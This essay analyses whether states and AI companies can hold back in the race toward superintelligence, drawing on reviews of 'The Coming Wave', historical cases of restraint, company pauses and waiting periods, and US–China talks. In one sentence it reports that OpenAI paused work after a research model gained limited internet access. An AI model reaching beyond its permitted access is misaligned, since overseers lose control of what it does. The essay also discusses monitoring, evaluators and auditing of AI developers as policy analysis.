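Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and the heads of other Chinese AI companies also say they want AGI. In its latest five-year plan, China promises to "explore development paths" toward AGI. But companies' ambitions are not a state crash programme, and Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which such a programme would need.

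Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This is only partly independent support, because two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already denied that a race to AGI was under way in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Ferguson, however, treats the superpowers' AI race as real. These views are easier to reconcile if he means a broad contest for technological power, which can exist without a race to AGI.

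This is all compatible with Aschenbrenner's view, because he predicts that China will race once it "wakes up" to AGI. But it suggests that there is still time to seek an agreement first, and that an American crash programme might itself wake China up. Suleyman and Bhaskar recognise that fear of an arms race can start one, but they treat China's drive for AI leadership as proof that the contest has begun. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that profit currently drives the race to AGI more than state rivalry does, the race would be easier to contain, since Chapter 8 itself treats companies as easier to restrain than a foreign rival.

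| Account | What drives the race | Can anyone stop it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | Five incentives, especially state rivalry | Probably not | Take ten steps toward containment |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A large prize for finishing first, and enmity between teams | They model how to make it safer, not how to stop it | Build trust and merge teams |
| Bostrom | Varied motives in a world with weak policing and governance | Only with much stronger institutions | Consider far more surveillance and global governance |
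| Aschenbrenner | The military power of superintelligence | Only once one side is clearly winning | Win, then offer China a deal |
| Katzke and Futerman | Fear that the other side is racing | Yes, with enough trust | Agree not to build superintelligence, and verify it |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Competition between American companies, and talk of a race with China | Yes, since China has not joined the race to AGI | Cooperate with China on safety |

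## Whether states, companies and researchers can resist the incentives

Models of AI races show when competitors would hold back, but the evidence on whether real competitors do so comes from older technologies and, since the summer of 2026, from AI companies.

### Past cases of restraint

Scott Shapiro, a legal scholar who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for the Guardian in 2023, pointed out that societies do sometimes enforce limits. His example was the Chinese scientist who went to prison for editing the genes of twin girls. The punishment came too late to prevent the births, so the technology was limited rather than stopped. It is also a fairly easy case, because edited babies offer no government a military advantage and no company a quick profit.

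*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists cases where more was at stake. One is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. AI Impacts values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up even preliminary experiments. Another is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to get results faster. AI Impacts estimates that doing without such trials for COVID-19 led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives.

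These sums are not far below PwC's forecast for AI, but they measure a technology's value to the world. Nobody could have collected trillions of dollars by cooling the planet, whereas AI companies charge their customers directly. The cases are good evidence that people forgo enormous shared benefits, but weaker evidence that a company will forgo its own profits.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because a state that builds them gets the advantage itself. Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which were abandoned. This is direct evidence against the idea that governments never give up a strategically valuable technology. However, some of these states had a substitute for the weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, which also helped to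 protect them. No outside power could offer the United States or China that kind of protection in exchange for giving up AI.

Maas also explains that people underestimate restraint because the weapons states built are better known than the ones they decided against. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, for example, was never carried out. Sometimes a mistaken belief was enough to hold a technology back. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The book's historical law also fails to account for technologies that were held back.

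Their best reply is that AI is omni-use. Every AI model is useful for something and earns money that pays for the next one, whereas a half-finished bomb is worthless. Maas largely concedes this. He found that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to build and paid nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged all of these conditions weak or absent for AI, though public opinion may be changing. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some AI leaders privately worry about a growing public and political backlash. Still, Maas's cases mostly show governments stopping particular weapons and projects, and none involves a general-purpose technology that was already making money for thousands of firms.

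### Whether states have to race

Peter Khooshabeh, a cognitive scientist at a US Army laboratory, and Robert Underwood, an army colonel, reviewed the book for Joint Force Quarterly in 2025. They accept that competition follows once leaders adopt a nation-state's viewpoint, but argue that taking this viewpoint is "a choice we are free to make" and that people could choose détente. They also find Suleyman's reliance on the nation-state inconsistent, because if almost anyone can eventually use Chinese or American advances, no single state can contain them. Containment therefore has to be international, and states have to give up some sovereignty.

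Suleyman and Bhaskar can answer that the two sides have to choose détente together, because it is risky for a government that chooses it alone. Giving up sovereignty is also a lot to ask of governments that do not yet trust each other enough to allow inspections of their data centres. But Khooshabeh and Underwood are right that rivalry can change, and the United States and China have at least begun to talk.

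After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

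So far this is a small step toward monitoring. Through an incident channel, each government learns only about accidents the other chooses to report, which is not enough to verify that anyone is holding back. But an accident report need not reveal who is ahead, which is an advantage because races in Armstrong and colleagues' model usually get more dangerous when teams know this. The guardrails could slow development if they became rules, but neither government has published any. A rule about military decisions would restrict how armies use AI but leave companies free to build it as fast as before.

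People who want a slowdown disagree about what the United States should do next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips.

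Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Pausing first would test Khooshabeh and Underwood's claim in a way that summits cannot, though the United States would lose part of its lead if China kept racing.

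### What companies have given up

Many people inside the companies describe the incentives much as Suleyman and Bhaskar do. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

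Since then, two of the leading companies have each slowed down on their own. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

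Delaying the training run may substantially affect Anthropic's place in the race, but it hardly slows the technology. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Most of the time is not lost, because research continues during the delay.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. This could matter more than its other promise. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long such waits would postpone superintelligence. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

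| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
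| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait can delay AI development by more than 14 days because it applies to each new model in turn. The extra delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

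The companies have also kept raising money. On November 19, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. David Karpf had already complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". OpenAI postponed its own offering. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and it launched a range of new products on September 29, during its pause.

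Both companies held back their riskiest work while the rest of the business carried on. That makes such pauses easier to repeat, but also a weak test of whether companies can resist the profit motive. A pause that made a company lose customers would be a stronger test.

Amodei thinks competition can reward caution too. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the ambition and rivalry that Suleyman and Bhaskar describe can sometimes promote safety. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Rivals are also more likely to copy a practice that takes little effort than one that would delay them by months.

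An agreement could spare companies from having to slow down alone. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is about monitoring, and asks for four layers of checks, with a role for outside evaluators and for independent oversight by each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

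On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing that AI companies agree to limit how much smarter than people AI may get. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This could slow the race itself, but it is only a proposal.

Basu does not name Microsoft, where Suleyman runs AI development, among the companies that signed the accord. When Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, he set out his approach in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and said he wanted to build advanced AI that stays under human control and focuses on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis.

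In September 2026, after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Suleyman joined the calls for coordination. The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* reported that the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft had made appeals similar to Amodei's, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta subtly disagreed. In late November, Amodei insisted that AI must answer to democracy and accused rival chief executives of offering slogans. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Suleyman agreed.

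Suleyman has therefore stayed close to the book's position, which is to keep building and to ask for rules that bind everyone. That makes sense for someone who believes the argument in Chapter 8, since one company dropping out changes little. Someone who simply wanted to build superintelligence would have reason to do the same, so his conduct is weak evidence of whether the argument is right.

### How open research still is

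Chapter 8's account of open research has held up less well than its account of profit. Leading companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and Mills reports that they are developing models that some employees consider too powerful ever to release. This secrecy would be hard to explain if scientists' culture of openness were as strong as Suleyman and Bhaskar suggest. Commercial rivalry and fear of misuse seem to have outweighed that culture at the leading companies.

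But a technology can spread even if only one capable developer publishes it. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. By December 3 the model led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

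Moonshot had tried to make the model safer by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Someone who downloads the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

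Moonshot's choice still counts as restraint, because the company accepted a worse score to reduce misuse. But it limited only one ability, and only slightly, and did not limit who has the model. The American companies' secrecy does limit who has their models, but only for a while. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so if Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, an ability that an American company withholds today may be free to download within a year or two.

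Secrecy also makes monitoring harder. When companies published most of their work, outsiders could follow it. A company can now use an unreleased model for its own research without anyone outside knowing what the model can do. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has already let some in.

### Whether the ten steps could work

Several reviewers accept much of the book's account of the problem but doubt its solutions. Shapiro questioned whether the ten steps could overcome incentives as strong as those Suleyman describes. Brad Worley, an Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Air University, thinks it exaggerates the threat and also calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost.

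Mitcham and Fuchs object in particular to the proposed Apollo programme for AI safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was very hard, but everyone could tell whether it had succeeded. People disagree about what safe AI would look like, and a large budget does not settle that disagreement. Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. They wonder whether Suleyman suffers from "pessimism aversion", his own term for the habit of looking away from bad news.

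McCluskey's complaint is nearly the opposite of Worley's. He finds the advice "likely too ordinary" for the size of the problem. He also worries that one big safety project could discourage unusual approaches while researchers disagree on how to give an AI its goals. Worley and McCluskey could both be right, since a treaty can be very hard to negotiate and still be too weak.

Suleyman anticipates that readers may find the book inconsistent. "Such a contradictory view", he writes, "is the most honest assessment of where we are". This is a fair answer to anyone who wants the book to be simply for or against technology, because AI may well cure diseases and also help people build weapons. But it describes his mixed feelings toward technology and doesn't explain how ten steps could defeat incentives he calls unstoppable. Elsewhere he writes that the evidence is against containment but that "temperamentally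 I remain an optimist", which is also honest but gives no reason to expect containment to succeed.

Suleyman is more persuasive when he answers the common claim that because we build technology, we can fix the problems it causes. He argues that no group exists that could act as this "we", and that people will have to create one. His answer at least identifies what the remedy needs, and it fits the view that AI races are a coordination problem.

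Companies have adopted auditing more readily than any other step, but it shows that a measure can be in place without working. Amodei compares Anthropic's evaluators to the regulators who oversee banks. Karpf objects that bank regulators work only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, and nobody can yet punish an AI company in the same way. Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well.
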